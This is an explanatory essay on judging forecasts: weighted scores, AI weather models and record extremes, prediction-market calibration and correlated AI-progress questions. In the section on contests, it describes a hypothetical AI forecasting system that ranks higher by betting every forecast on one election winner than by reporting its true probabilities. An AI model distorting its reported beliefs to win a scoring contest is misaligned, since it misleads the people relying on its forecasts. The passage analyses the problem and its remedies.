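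Statisticians disagree about how much weighting helps. Lerch and colleagues simulated how often a standard significance test would identify the better of two forecasts, and found that weighted scores did not consistently beat plain ones. When one of the forecasts was the true distribution, a test using the plain log score came close to the theoretical limit, as the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies. Weighted scores could also mislead when the threshold was very high. If no outcome exceeds the threshold, the score depends only on how much probability each forecaster put beyond it, and the one who put less there wins. In a simulation where one forecaster underestimated how common large outcomes were, raising the threshold made the test favour that forecaster more often. A weighted score is therefore weak evidence of who understands catastrophes better when the record contains none.

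Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, replied that these simulations missed the purpose of weighting. A reader who cares only about large losses doesn't mind if a forecast is poor at predicting gains. In one of their simulations, one forecast was right about positive values and wrong about negative ones, and the other did the reverse. Neither was better over the whole range, so unweighted scores could not separate them. Scores weighted towards high values favoured the forecast that was right about positive values. Holzmann and Klar also proved that one weighted version of the log score gives the most powerful test among scores that depend only on the region of interest.

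Holzmann and Klar's example from financial markets is less decisive. They compared two models' one-day-ahead forecasts of returns on Deutsche Bank shares. One of the models allowed for lopsided returns. The models' plain log scores did not differ significantly (the test statistic was −0.39, where about 2 in either direction is significant). On falls of 1% or more, the model that allowed for lopsided returns did better on the authors' preferred weighted score, with a statistic of 2.38. For gains, the other model did better, with a statistic of −1.93. Holzmann and Klar call that model "clearly superior" for gains, but the result falls just short of significance at the usual 5% level.

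The two papers answer different questions. The plain log score better shows which forecast is closer to the truth overall, while a weighted score can show which is better for a particular purpose. Both papers reject scoring only the cases where an extreme event occurred.

### The dispute over AI weather models

This problem was central to a dispute in 2026 about AI weather models. Traditional models forecast the weather by solving equations of atmospheric motion. AI models learn patterns from decades of past weather and cost far less to run. They often match or beat the traditional models on average scores, but meteorologists wanted to know whether the AI models could predict weather more extreme than anything in their training data.

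Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). According to Van Velthoven and colleagues, Zhang's team took local heat, cold and wind records for 1979–2017 from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and examined forecasts of later weather that broke them. The AI models predicted too few record-breaking events and underestimated how far the weather would exceed the old records. Their errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI models have a structural weakness in forecasting unprecedented weather.

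Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that even an ideal model could show this pattern. Developers usually train such models to minimise squared error, which leads them to forecast the average of all the ways the weather might develop. The perfect forecast in the simulation above was such an average. On average it fell short of each outcome by two-thirds of that outcome's value, so its shortfall also grew as outcomes became more extreme. HRES forecasts one possible course of the weather instead of an average, so it predicts extremes more often, whether or not they happen.

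Several groups then compared the models in ways that counted false alarms. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) compared 2020 forecasts from the four models that Zhang and colleagues had used. The researchers converted each model's forecasts into probabilities with the same statistical method. They then scored every case, about 20 million for each variable and forecast length, with the threshold-weighted CRPS. The AI models, especially GraphCast and FuXi, gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings. But the researchers fitted the conversion to the same data they scored it on, so the results show how much information the forecasts contained, not how well a user could have done at the time.

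#### How the choice of score changed the ranking

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shares three authors with the first paper, including Lerch. It compared HRES with Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and a newer AI model, Aurora, using forecasts started at 708 times in 2022, for one to ten days ahead. Records were again defined relative to 1979–2017. In cases where a record was broken, HRES generally had the lowest squared error, which reproduced the main finding of Zhang and colleagues. From the paper's error rates, we can work out how each model would have done for every 100 heat records on land.

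| Model | Records forecast | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES missed the fewest records, so it would win any comparison based on misses alone. But it also predicted about 152 records for every 100 that occurred, and about two-thirds of those predictions were wrong. Its misses and false alarms add up to 146 errors, compared with 84 for Aurora. Someone who never predicted a record would make 100 errors, and Finley's critics made the same kind of comparison. This count is also biased, because it treats a missed heat record and a false alarm as equally bad. A city that can open cooling centres cheaply might reasonably prefer HRES because it misses fewer records.

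The researchers also used a weighted squared error that Taggart had proposed for single-number forecasts. For a high threshold a, a forecast x and an outcome y, it is

S(x, y) = (y − a)₊² − (x − a)₊² − 2(y − x)(x − a)₊,

where (·)₊ means that negative values count as zero. On this measure HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer ranges, and Aurora generally came first. But the formula isn't neutral between the two kinds of error. With a threshold of 40°C, forecasting 39°C when the temperature reaches 41°C costs 1 point, while forecasting 41°C when it reaches 39°C costs 3. False alarms made up 86% of HRES's total penalty for heat.

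Despite this asymmetry, a forecaster asked to report the average she expects should still report it honestly, because Taggart proved that it is her best answer. HRES doesn't report an average, though, so the score suits the AI models better. Biegert and colleagues acknowledge this, and say the measure may not suit users for whom a missed hazard does more harm than a false alarm. When they split the scores into parts, the models had similar discrimination, meaning that their forecasts carried similar information about where extremes were likely, apart from Pangu-Weather, which was weakest. Most of the difference in scores came from miscalibration. HRES issued too many extreme forecasts for this score, and the AI models issued too few for the score restricted to records.

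#### Comparing probabilities directly

Newer AI models avoid some of this trouble by producing ensembles, which are sets of possible forecasts that users can turn into probabilities. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared two of these models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They examined heat over land in 2022 and scored every case, including those without a record. They also tested the ECMWF ensemble with a standard statistical correction for its known biases.

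| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for heat records, three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | – | 39–45% |
| ECMWF, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

Both AI models beat ECMWF's ensemble on the Brier score and missed fewer records, so the original ranking reversed even on a measure based only on records. The corrected ECMWF ensemble shows why that measure is unreliable. It missed as few records as the AI models, partly because its forecasts implied about 39% more heat records than occurred, but its Brier score was clearly worse.

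Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind in 2022, with records from 1979–2021. Two days ahead, all four beat ECMWF's ensemble on a weighted CRPS, by 18% to 34% for heat records and by 34% to 41% for cold records. On wind, three were 16% to 19% better, but the fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse.

In their results, WeatherNext 2's weighted score for heat records was 21% better than ECMWF's, but its forecasts were 3% worse when a record fell. About 99% of its improvement came from cases in which no record fell. The gap was wider for extreme records, which beat the old record by more than twice the typical year-to-year variation. For these, its weighted score was 61% better, but its forecasts were 18% worse when such a record occurred. The 18% is very uncertain because the data contained only 28 extreme records, many probably from the same heatwaves.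 ECMWF's ensemble had implied about eight times as many extreme records as occurred. Avoiding false alarms is a skill, but someone planning for heatwaves would want to know that it accounted for nearly all of the gain.

The results also depended on which data were treated as the truth. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's own analysis, its estimate of the state of the atmosphere when each forecast began. That analysis contained 795,818 heat records in 2022, counting each place and time separately. ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 appeared in both. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 instead, the AI models lost most of their advantage, and ECMWF's ensemble predicted records better than they did at some times of day. The AI models did better again when compared with measurements from 5,778 weather stations, though by a smaller margin. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for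 records by 10% three days ahead and by 19% three and a half days ahead.

The choice of data even affected the original comparison of single forecasts, which Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated for 2020. For heat and cold records in ERA5, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when measured against ERA5, but larger errors when measured against ECMWF's analysis. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either dataset. That result may reflect a real weakness in the AI models, but it can't settle the question because the comparison includes only records that occurred.

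These studies cast serious doubt on the claim that AI models in general forecast record-breaking temperatures worse than physics-based models. The evidence on wind is more mixed. Each study covers a single year, and none shows that AI models can forecast every kind of unprecedented weather.

### What a list of misses can still do

The forecaster's dilemma is a decisive objection to ranking forecasters by their misses, but it doesn't apply to a per-event report, which includes the false alarms and the quiet days. The comparison of HRES with Aurora depended on counts of both. Even readers who care only about disasters therefore need the full table. They can also use it to group the forecasts by probability, apply a weighted score or give missed disasters more weight than false alarms.

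Studying misses to find out why they happened is also fair. An engineer who examines crashed aircraft doesn't need a representative sample of flights, because the aim isn't to estimate how safe flying is. During the July 2022 heatwave, the temperature in London rose above every forecast in ECMWF's ensemble, even those made twelve hours ahead. This suggested that the ensemble's forecasts were too close together. Wessel and colleagues checked this against all their forecasts and found that at short range the ensemble's spread was only 65% to 70% of what its typical errors justified.

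The claim that AI models can't forecast beyond their training data also began with a pattern in their misses. The hypothesis was reasonable, but a perfect forecast would have produced much the same pattern. To test it, researchers had to examine the probability the models gave to a record in all cases, including those where no record was set.

Forecasts about AI need the same check. Whoever predicted the fastest progress will always look best on a list of milestones that arrived sooner than forecasters expected. Such a list would include the four AI outcomes from the 2022 tournament but leave out SWE-bench Verified from the AI Digest survey, because the best score fell short of the median forecast.

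## Does good calibration excuse a conspicuous miss?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 95 cents implies a chance of about 95%. That was roughly Francesca Hong's price on two such markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, on the eve of Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor in August 2026. David Crowley beat her by less than half a percentage point. *Prediction markets’ reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that Polymarket deleted a post that had put Hong at 96%. Kalshi's co-founder Luana Lopes Lara answered critics with "5% is not 0%".

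Two months later, the journal PNAS published a study by Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues of 1,014,122 forecasts from Kalshi, Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus. According to its abstract, which Tabarrok (2026) quotes in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, events with a forecast probability of p% happened about p% of the time. What happened in Wisconsin is compatible with this, because favourites at 95% in well-calibrated markets should lose about 5% of the time.

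### How many favourites should lose?

Suppose 20 independent races each have a favourite with a forecast 95% chance of winning. The chance that all 20 win is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so at least one will lose 64% of the time even if every forecast is exactly right. Similar calculations show when misses are too improbable for bad luck to be a good explanation.

| Favourites at 95% | Number of losses | Chance of at least that many |
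|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 64% |
| 20 | 2 | 26% |
| 20 | 4 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 5 | 56% |
| 100 | 8 | 13% |
| 100 | 10 | 3% |
| 100 | 12 | 0.4% |

Ten losses in 100 races would therefore be real evidence that the prices were too high, but only if the races were independent and were chosen before the results were known. A polling error that affects many races will produce clusters of upsets, and a critic who starts from ten upsets can usually find some group of 100 races that contains them.

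One upset adds little evidence, as measured by the likelihood ratio between two claims: that these favourites lose 5% of the time, and that they lose 10% of the time. Each loss favours the 10% claim by 2 to 1, and each win favours the 5% claim by 0.95 to 0.90, so about 13 wins cancel out one loss. Ten losses and 90 wins would favour the 10% claim by about 8 to 1.

Hong's defeat is also weak evidence that another source would have done better, because polling firms had predicted an easy win for her too. The narrow margin is informative, but the Brier score doesn't reflect it. The markets scored about 0.90 on the question. They would have scored 0.0025 if Hong had won by half a point, although anyone who expected an easy win would have been almost as wrong about the state of the race. A forecast of her vote share would have revealed that error whoever won.

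Kalshi's defence is sound, but the same reasoning limits how much credit the markets deserve for their successes. Grigera Naón writes that they had gained a reputation for being nearly infallible by correctly forecasting every state in the 2024 presidential election. Most states were never in doubt, and the contested ones tend to swing together, so this was a much smaller achievement than correctly forecasting 50 uncertain, independent events.

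News coverage can make the opposite mistake and judge markets by a few misses. Grigera Naón mentions two earlier upsets in which favourites at about 75% lost. Spencer Pratt failed to advance from the Los Angeles mayoral primary, and Thomas Massie lost a Republican primary in Kentucky. Straight Arrow's *Can prediction markets foresee elections?* called the markets' record in two California races "pretty much a coin toss" because they had picked both winners but not the runners-up. Favourites at 75% should lose one race in four, and neither article reports how many other favourites won.

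### What the PNAS study found

The study's forecasts cover ten years and 12 subject areas, from elections to technology, and were made between a few hours and several years before the events. Michael Gilead, the Tel Aviv University psychologist who led the research, told Globes in an interview that 80% of the questions were about sport and economics (*החוקר שבדק מיליון הימורים ומוכן להמר בעצמו על תוצאות הבחירות*).

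According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), prices were already well calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life, so calibration didn't depend on last-minute prices. Prices became more accurate later mainly because traders got better at telling which events would happen. But the quarter mark of a short contract can still be close to the result. If a contract opens eight hours before a football match ends, the quarter mark comes six hours before the result, compared with three years for a four-year contract.

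The study also found that prices were systematically too high for events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for events involving elections. Gilead told Globes that security events the markets priced at 75% happened only about 63% of the time.

That error is larger than it may look. If 63% of such events happen, a forecast of 75% has a mean Brier score of

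0.63 × 0.25² + 0.37 × 0.75² = 0.2475.

Saying 50% every time would score 0.25. So on this group of questions, the markets did hardly better than someone who knew nothing.

Even this group mixes two kinds of question. Gilead said that people predicted war more accurately than peace, probably because their hopes for peace affected their judgement. A reader who lowered every security forecast by 12 points would therefore correct some forecasts too much and others too little.

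The preprint *The knowability of the future* suggested that the future may be knowable "earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The published abstract is more modest, saying that the forecasts gave informative estimates of how likely events were, but not certainty about individual events. The later wording fits the evidence better, because calibration across a million forecasts shows that the probabilities are generally trustworthy, but not that anyone could have known how a particular event would turn out.

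### How a good average can flatter

#### Easy questions

Many contracts are almost certain to resolve one way, and they can hide large errors on the rest. Suppose a record has 100 security questions forecast at 75%, of which 63 resolve yes, and 900 questions forecast at 1%, of which nine resolve yes.

| Questions | Gap between forecast and frequency | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at 75% | 12 points | 0.2475 |
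| 900 at 1% | 0 points | 0.0099 |
| All 1,000 | 1.2 points on average | 0.034 |

A company could truthfully advertise that its forecasts were within about one percentage point on average. A customer who cared about the 100 uncertain questions would learn almost nothing from that claim.

The same effect makes scores hard to compare between subjects. Laidlaw Scholars Network's *Polymarket Calibration Analysis Across 4 Domains*, a student project, found that Brier scores shortly before resolution were about 0.02 for elections and 0.199 for professional basketball games. A perfectly calibrated market would score about 0.02 if every favourite stood at 98%, so the election figure may mean only that most of those races were nearly settled, while basketball games are much closer contests.

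#### Late prices

The choice of date matters for a similar reason. In the student project, scores for film awards improved from 0.164 to 0.130 as the result approached, partly because traders had learned from earlier ceremonies. If a market moves from 60% a month before an event to 95% the day before and 99% during the count, and the event happens, its Brier score falls from 0.16 to 0.0025 and then to 0.0001. Someone who needed to act a month ahead would have had only the 60% forecast.

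One remedy is to score the market every day. The forecasting company Hypermind (2026) computes daily Brier scores in an accuracy report, using the last traded price on days without trades. Readers can then see how accurate the forecasts were at each point before the result.

#### Several contracts for one event

Markets often divide one event into several contracts. On Kalshi, for example, people can bet on the next day's high temperature in US cities (Crosier 2026, *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*). One contract might cover 81°F or lower, another 82–83°F, and so on up to 90°F or higher. Exactly one of these six contracts pays.

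If the six prices add up to 100%, their average is one-sixth, and exactly one-sixth of the contracts resolve yes. The overall average price therefore matches the overall frequency however bad the forecast was, so the match is no evidence of skill. Calibration at each price level can still be poor, since contracts priced at 40% could resolve yes only 20% of the time.

Extra contracts on the same event also make a record look larger than it is. The million in the PNAS abstract is a count of contracts and questions, so the number of separate events is probably much smaller. This hardly matters for the overall result, because even 100,000 independent events would be plenty. It matters more for a subject with only a few hundred contracts, many of which could concern the same war or election. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) explains that Kalshi's contract codes show which contracts belong to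 the same event, so researchers can often group them.

A pooled record could count the Wisconsin primary four times, because Hong and Crowley each had a price on both markets. The entries would be different kinds of error, since Crowley's win was a miss and Hong's contract was a false alarm. A list that covered only misses and used only the favourites' contracts would therefore omit the most famous upset of the season.

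### Upsets in 645 primaries

In late October 2026, the Campaign for Accountability, a Washington advocacy group, published an analysis of how often upsets occurred across 645 primaries, comparing Kalshi's odds on the day before the vote with the results. HR NEWS (2026) reports that in the races the group classed as competitive, underdogs won about 30% more often than the odds implied. The 30% is relative, so underdogs priced at 20% would have won about 26% of the time.

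The news outlet The Lever introduced the findings with the story of Angie Nixon, who won Florida's Democratic primary for the Senate by more than ten points. Kalshi had given her a 5% chance, according to the analysis. Her win adds little to the statistical case. If 200 of the 645 primaries had a favourite at 95%, about ten such upsets would be expected even with well-calibrated forecasts.

The count of competitive races is better evidence, but its value depends on what "competitive" means. If the group selected races by their odds, such as all those with a favourite below 90%, it fixed the sample before the results were known and the test is fair. That rule would leave out both Nixon's race and Hong's. If the group selected races with close results, even perfect odds could look biased. Suppose 100 favourites each have a 90% chance of winning and ten of them lose, all narrowly. If we exclude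 45 races that the favourite won easily, underdogs won ten of the remaining 55, or 18%, though their true chance was 10%.

The number of competitive races matters too. Suppose the underdogs had an average chance of 25%. With 40 races, we would expect ten upsets, and 30% more would be 13. Luck alone would produce at least that many about 18% of the time. With 200 races, we would expect 50 upsets, and 30% more would be 65. Luck alone would produce at least that many only about 1% of the time.

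Kalshi has dismissed critical research before. When Vanderbilt University researchers questioned the accuracy of political markets in the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign, its head of media relations said their method "completely misunderstands prediction markets", according to DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* The founders' reply about Wisconsin, that 5% is not 0%, would not answer the Campaign for Accountability. It explains why some underdogs win, but the group claims that too many did.

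The PNAS study doesn't settle the matter either. It found that the platforms underestimated the chances of election events, which could mean that underdogs won more often than their prices implied, as the Campaign for Accountability reports, or that favourites did. To tell which, readers need the election results at each price level, with one contract counted per race.

### Calibrated but uninformative

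The economics blogger Decker (2026) objects in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* that calibration is the wrong standard, for the same reason that giving every cardinal a 1% chance was a poor forecast of the papal election. He imagines two markets on a sports league without draws. One gives every team a 50% chance in every game, while the other gives one team in each game a 100% chance and is wrong 1% of the time.

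| Market | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Certain, wrong 1% of the time | 0.0001 | 0.2401 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

This is a good objection to ranking markets by calibration alone, and Decker uses the Brier score instead. It applies less to the PNAS study, which also found that discrimination improved over time. That study compared the markets' Brier scores with a coin toss and other benchmarks, although a coin toss is easy to beat where most contracts resolve no.

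Decker made harder comparisons and found that prediction markets consistently beat the alternatives he tested, except sports betting odds. These alternatives included Uppsala University's system for forecasting deaths in armed conflict. If that result holds up, market prices add information about geopolitics, even though the PNAS study found them too high on that subject.

Perfect calibration wouldn't have helped a Wisconsin campaign donor much, either. Suppose the markets had given Hong and Crowley 50% each, and had done the same for the two leading candidates in every other primary. In two-candidate races, those forecasts would have been perfectly calibrated as a group, and nobody would have called Crowley's win a miss. But they would have been worse forecasts if most favourites did win. A forecaster can always avoid embarrassment by moving probabilities towards the base rate.

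### Applying the average to one kind of event

A pooled calibration curve describes a typical forecast in the pool. Suppose that 2% of the contracts priced at 95% are about elections and the favourites in them win only 85% of the time, while every other contract at that price is perfectly calibrated. The pooled frequency would be

0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 85% = 94.8%.

Election favourites could lose three times as often as their prices implied, and the calibration curve would still look almost perfect. This is a real concern for markets dominated by sport, which accounts for more than 85% of Kalshi's trading volume, according to Congressional Research Service figures cited by HR NEWS. Broad claims about accuracy also affect policy. In June 2026, the US agency that regulates these markets proposed a rule that would make election contracts easier to offer, and wrote that many prediction markets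 had become "reliable and accurate information sources".

Gilead was cautious about applying his results to a particular election. He told Globes that prediction markets might not beat polls in Israel, where polls have been fairly accurate and less money is traded. He also worried that political operatives could spend a few thousand dollars to move prices just before a vote. Decker did not find that markets with more money were generally more accurate, so low volume may be a weaker reason for doubt than Gilead suggests, though the risk of manipulation would remain.

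The best evidence about a kind of event is a record of similar events, which builds up quickly for some subjects. Crosier studied five years of daily temperature markets in seven cities and found that they beat the best single public forecast in six. Across all the cities, the markets' root mean squared error was about 10% lower after the first hour of trading. Someone deciding how much electricity a city will need tomorrow can rely on this result without assuming that the same traders understand elections. Contested primaries for governor are much rarer, so a comparable record would take decades to build or would have to include other kinds of election.

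AI is harder still, because the nearest category in the PNAS study is technology, which could cover anything from product launches to scientific breakthroughs. Traders may also know little about specialised subjects. In *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (Ahart, 2026), Borghesi warns that a price on a scientific risk may reflect short-term sentiment or the wording of the contract.

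The PNAS study advises users to allow for known biases, NEWSru.co.il reports, and prices in technology markets tended to be too high. But expert panels' forecasts for several AI benchmarks were too low. Lowering their forecasts for MATH or LiveCodeBench Pro to correct for the bias in technology markets would have made them less accurate.

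## How many independent tests does a record of AI forecasts contain?

The four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament provided fewer than four independent tests because they all depended partly on the general pace of AI progress. Most questions about AI capabilities also depend partly on that pace, so a forecaster who misjudges it will get many of them wrong together.

### Effective sample size

Suppose a forecaster's scores on n questions all have the same variance, σ², and the average correlation between pairs of scores is ρ. The variance of her mean score is

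(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With m independent questions it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective sample size:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The result is n if the scores are uncorrelated and 1 if they are perfectly correlated. In the 2022 tournament, 38 questions had resolved. With a ρ of 0.2, they count as 38 / 8.4, or about 4.5, independent questions. Four benchmarks with a ρ of 0.5 count as 1.6 independent questions.

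More questions of the same kind soon add little information, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.2, 1,000 questions are equivalent to slightly fewer than five independent ones.

These values of ρ are only illustrations, and the effective sample size is sensitive to them. If ten of the tournament's 38 questions had a correlation of 0.5 with each other and the rest were independent, the average correlation over all pairs would be only 0.03 and the effective sample size would be about 17. If all 38 had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the effective sample size would be about two.

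### How correlated are AI outcomes?

Scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated across AI models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.73, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for those in different categories. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found an average of 0.79 across 12 benchmarks and 96 versions of recent models, and every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a possible exception, a correlation of just 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. But it included pairs with as few as five models in common, and with so few the true correlation could be almost anything.

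We can't use these figures for ρ, because they compare models' scores and not forecasters' errors. Newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, which raises the correlations, but everyone expects this. We need to know whether a higher-than-expected score on one benchmark tends to come with higher-than-expected scores on others.

Removing the predictable part of progress gets closer to this. Zhu found that release dates explained about half of the variation in models' general ability. After he removed the time trend from each benchmark, one common factor still explained about 60% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, down from 75%, though the fall could be due to chance. Zhu also describes an earlier study by Ryan Kearns, in which removing the effect of model size instead lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48.

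The correlation between forecast errors could be lower still. In the AI Digest survey for 2025, the median forecasts were too low on some of the five benchmarks, too high on another and nearly exact on the rest. But one year isn't enough to establish the correlation, because it provides only one observation of the pace of progress.

The cause of the correlation also affects how long it will last. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible causes. Models may have a single underlying ability that improves everything, or developers may be working separately on many skills because customers want them all. In the second case, the correlation could weaken if developers changed their priorities. Anthropic's Claude models already show some sign of this, since they have tended to be strong at carrying out tasks on a computer and weaker at vision and advanced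 mathematics. A forecaster could therefore predict the general pace of progress correctly and still be wrong about a mathematics benchmark.

The forecasts themselves also affect ρ. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score can be rewritten as

(p − y)² = p² + (1 − 2p)y.

If a forecaster gives two positively correlated events less than 50% each, both scores get worse when the events happen, so the scores are also positively correlated. If she gives one event 20% and the other 80%, one score gets worse when the other improves. Someone who consistently expects either slow or fast progress therefore has a smaller effective sample size than someone with mixed expectations on the same questions.

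### One mistake counted ten times

Ignoring correlation makes the error bar on an average too narrow. Suppose a forecaster has a mean Brier score of 0.15 on 38 questions, and the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.20. If ρ is 0.2, the interval should be at least 2.9 times as wide (√8.4). At that width, it would run from about 0.005, which is nearly perfect, to 0.295, which is worse than saying 50% every time.

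Error bars in tests of language models are often too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small, which means the correct ones would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. Correlated questions may explain only part of this error.

A list of events can mislead in the same way. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that AI progress will be fast next year. She thinks each of ten milestones has an 82% chance of happening if it is fast and a 2% chance otherwise, so she gives each one

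0.1 × 82% + 0.9 × 2% = 10%.

A rival agrees with her about everything except the chance of fast progress, which he puts at 50%, so he gives each milestone a 42% chance. Eight of the ten milestones then happen.

| | If the milestones were independent | With the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Her probability of at least eight | 1 in 2.7 million | 1 in 14 |
| Likelihood ratio in the rival's favour | 40,000 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

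Her list of misses would have eight entries, and a full table would show eight large penalties. But she made at most one mistake, which was to give fast progress a 10% chance. The outcome is evidence against her, but only as much as one missed 10% forecast would be, and the rival's success likewise counts as only one good forecast. In this example, ρ is 0.64 and the ten milestones have an effective sample size of about 1.5.

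### Why correlation rewards gambling

A contest with one question favours extreme forecasts. If a forecaster believes an event has a 50% chance and knows that her two rivals have said 10% and 90%, she can't win by reporting 50%, because one of them will be closer to the outcome. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) uses this example to explain why contests need enough independent information to identify the best forecaster. A contest with a hundred questions may be little better at this than a contest with one question if the answers all depend on the same unknown.

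Paleka and colleagues imagine an AI system in September 2024 that has to answer forecasting questions about politics and the economy in 2025, such as whether the US government will resume collecting student loan payments. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election in November. To report its actual probability for each event, the system would estimate the probability under either winner and average the two, weighted by each candidate's chances. But it would have a better chance of ranking first if it picked one candidate and made every forecast as if that candidate had already won.

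They also give a simple mathematical model. Someone secretly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, every question has a two-thirds chance of resolving yes, and if it lands tails, every question has a one-third chance. The table shows the expected log score per question, where lower is better.

| Forecast on every question | Secret coin lands heads | Secret coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
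| 2/3 (bets on heads) | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 1/3 (bets on tails) | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 1/2 (honest) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the best score on average, but whichever way the coin lands, one of the gamblers is expected to beat her. She finishes first about 14% of the time with ten questions and only about 4% with 100, because luck on individual questions is less likely to put her ahead in a longer contest.

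Contests can reward gambling even when the questions are independent. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) simulated a tournament with five questions about quantities. A forecaster who knew the true distributions competed against 30 less accurate rivals. She finished in the top three 13.5% of the time if she reported honestly, 16.2% if she distorted one forecast, and 17.3% if she distorted two. In another simulation, with ten yes-or-no questions, some skilled forecasters randomly answered 0% or 100% on the question they thought closest to 50%. They reached the top five most often. Equally skilled forecasters who reported honestly did so least often, behind even the unskilled group.

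When questions are independent, a longer contest is a good way to reduce the incentive to distort forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen found that the gain from distorting a single forecast was much smaller after about ten questions. They also suggest awarding prizes by lottery, with more tickets for better scores, so that a forecaster gains from a good score even if she doesn't come first. It is hard to choose how many tickets a good score should earn. Forecasters have little reason to work hard if it earns too few, but they again have a reason to gamble if the best scores earn nearly all of them.

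Competitors do gamble in real contests. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) cites an annual contest on the data science website Kaggle to predict US college basketball games, in which each entrant may submit two sets of forecasts. But a table can mislead even if nobody gambles on purpose. If developers test many AI systems with different biases, the system that happened to assume the right election result, or the right pace of AI progress, will tend to come first. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current systems make such consistent bets, since the systems' forecasts often contradict each other.

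### Grouping questions and resampling the groups

The simplest remedy is to group questions by shared cause and give each question in a group less weight. In 2024 Metaculus proposed a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1) for each question in a group of N closely related ones. A group of three counts as 1.5 questions, and a group of 64 as about six. One of Metaculus's examples was a set of questions about whether each of 15 countries would confirm infections with a new strain of mpox. Those 15 questions would count as 3.75.

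The weights changed the rankings. One bot rose from 13th to 6th, largely because its three bad forecasts about geomagnetic storms now counted as 1.5 questions. Another fell from 18th to 36th. Metaculus acknowledges that reasonable people may choose different weights, so an organiser who sets them after seeing the results could favour a preferred forecaster. Metaculus planned to assign the weights for its next tournament when each question opened.

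An analyst can also use the groups to calculate a wider, more realistic confidence interval. In the usual method, bootstrapping, the analyst draws questions at random from the record, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original, and then calculates the mean score. After thousands of repetitions, the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the means. When questions are correlated, the analyst should draw whole groups instead of single questions, as *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing language models, does. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula that avoids resampling by adding the correlation within each group to the standard error.

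Both methods need a reasonable number of groups. If every question depends on the pace of AI progress and the analyst puts them all in one group, each resample is identical and the interval has zero width. The formula also gives a width of zero. Splitting the questions into mathematics, coding and other subjects avoids the zero-width interval, but it treats the subjects as independent when they share a main cause.

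Resampling blocks of time has a similar weakness. *Leakage-Aware Benchmarking of LLM Forecasting* (2026) measured a forecasting system's performance over 36 months. Treating the months as independent gave a 95% interval of −0.023 to 0.282 for its average performance. Resampling blocks of six consecutive months narrowed the interval to 0.039 to 0.228, which excluded zero. Neighbouring months had a slight negative correlation, so some narrowing was plausible, but 36 months contain only six separate blocks of that length. The researchers sensibly remained cautious about whether the system had any skill.

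Organisers can also reduce correlation when they choose the questions. Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* reports that staff picked questions by hand to cover varied themes and avoid related outcomes in the part of a 2025 tournament that compared bots with professional forecasters. This works well for measuring general forecasting skill, but it is less useful for a record of forecasts about AI, because removing every question that depends on the pace of progress would remove most of what readers want to know.

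### Using separate periods

Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several periods that don't overlap. The forecast dates must be separate too. If a forecaster answered questions about both 2025 and 2026 in September 2024, the same election would affect both sets.

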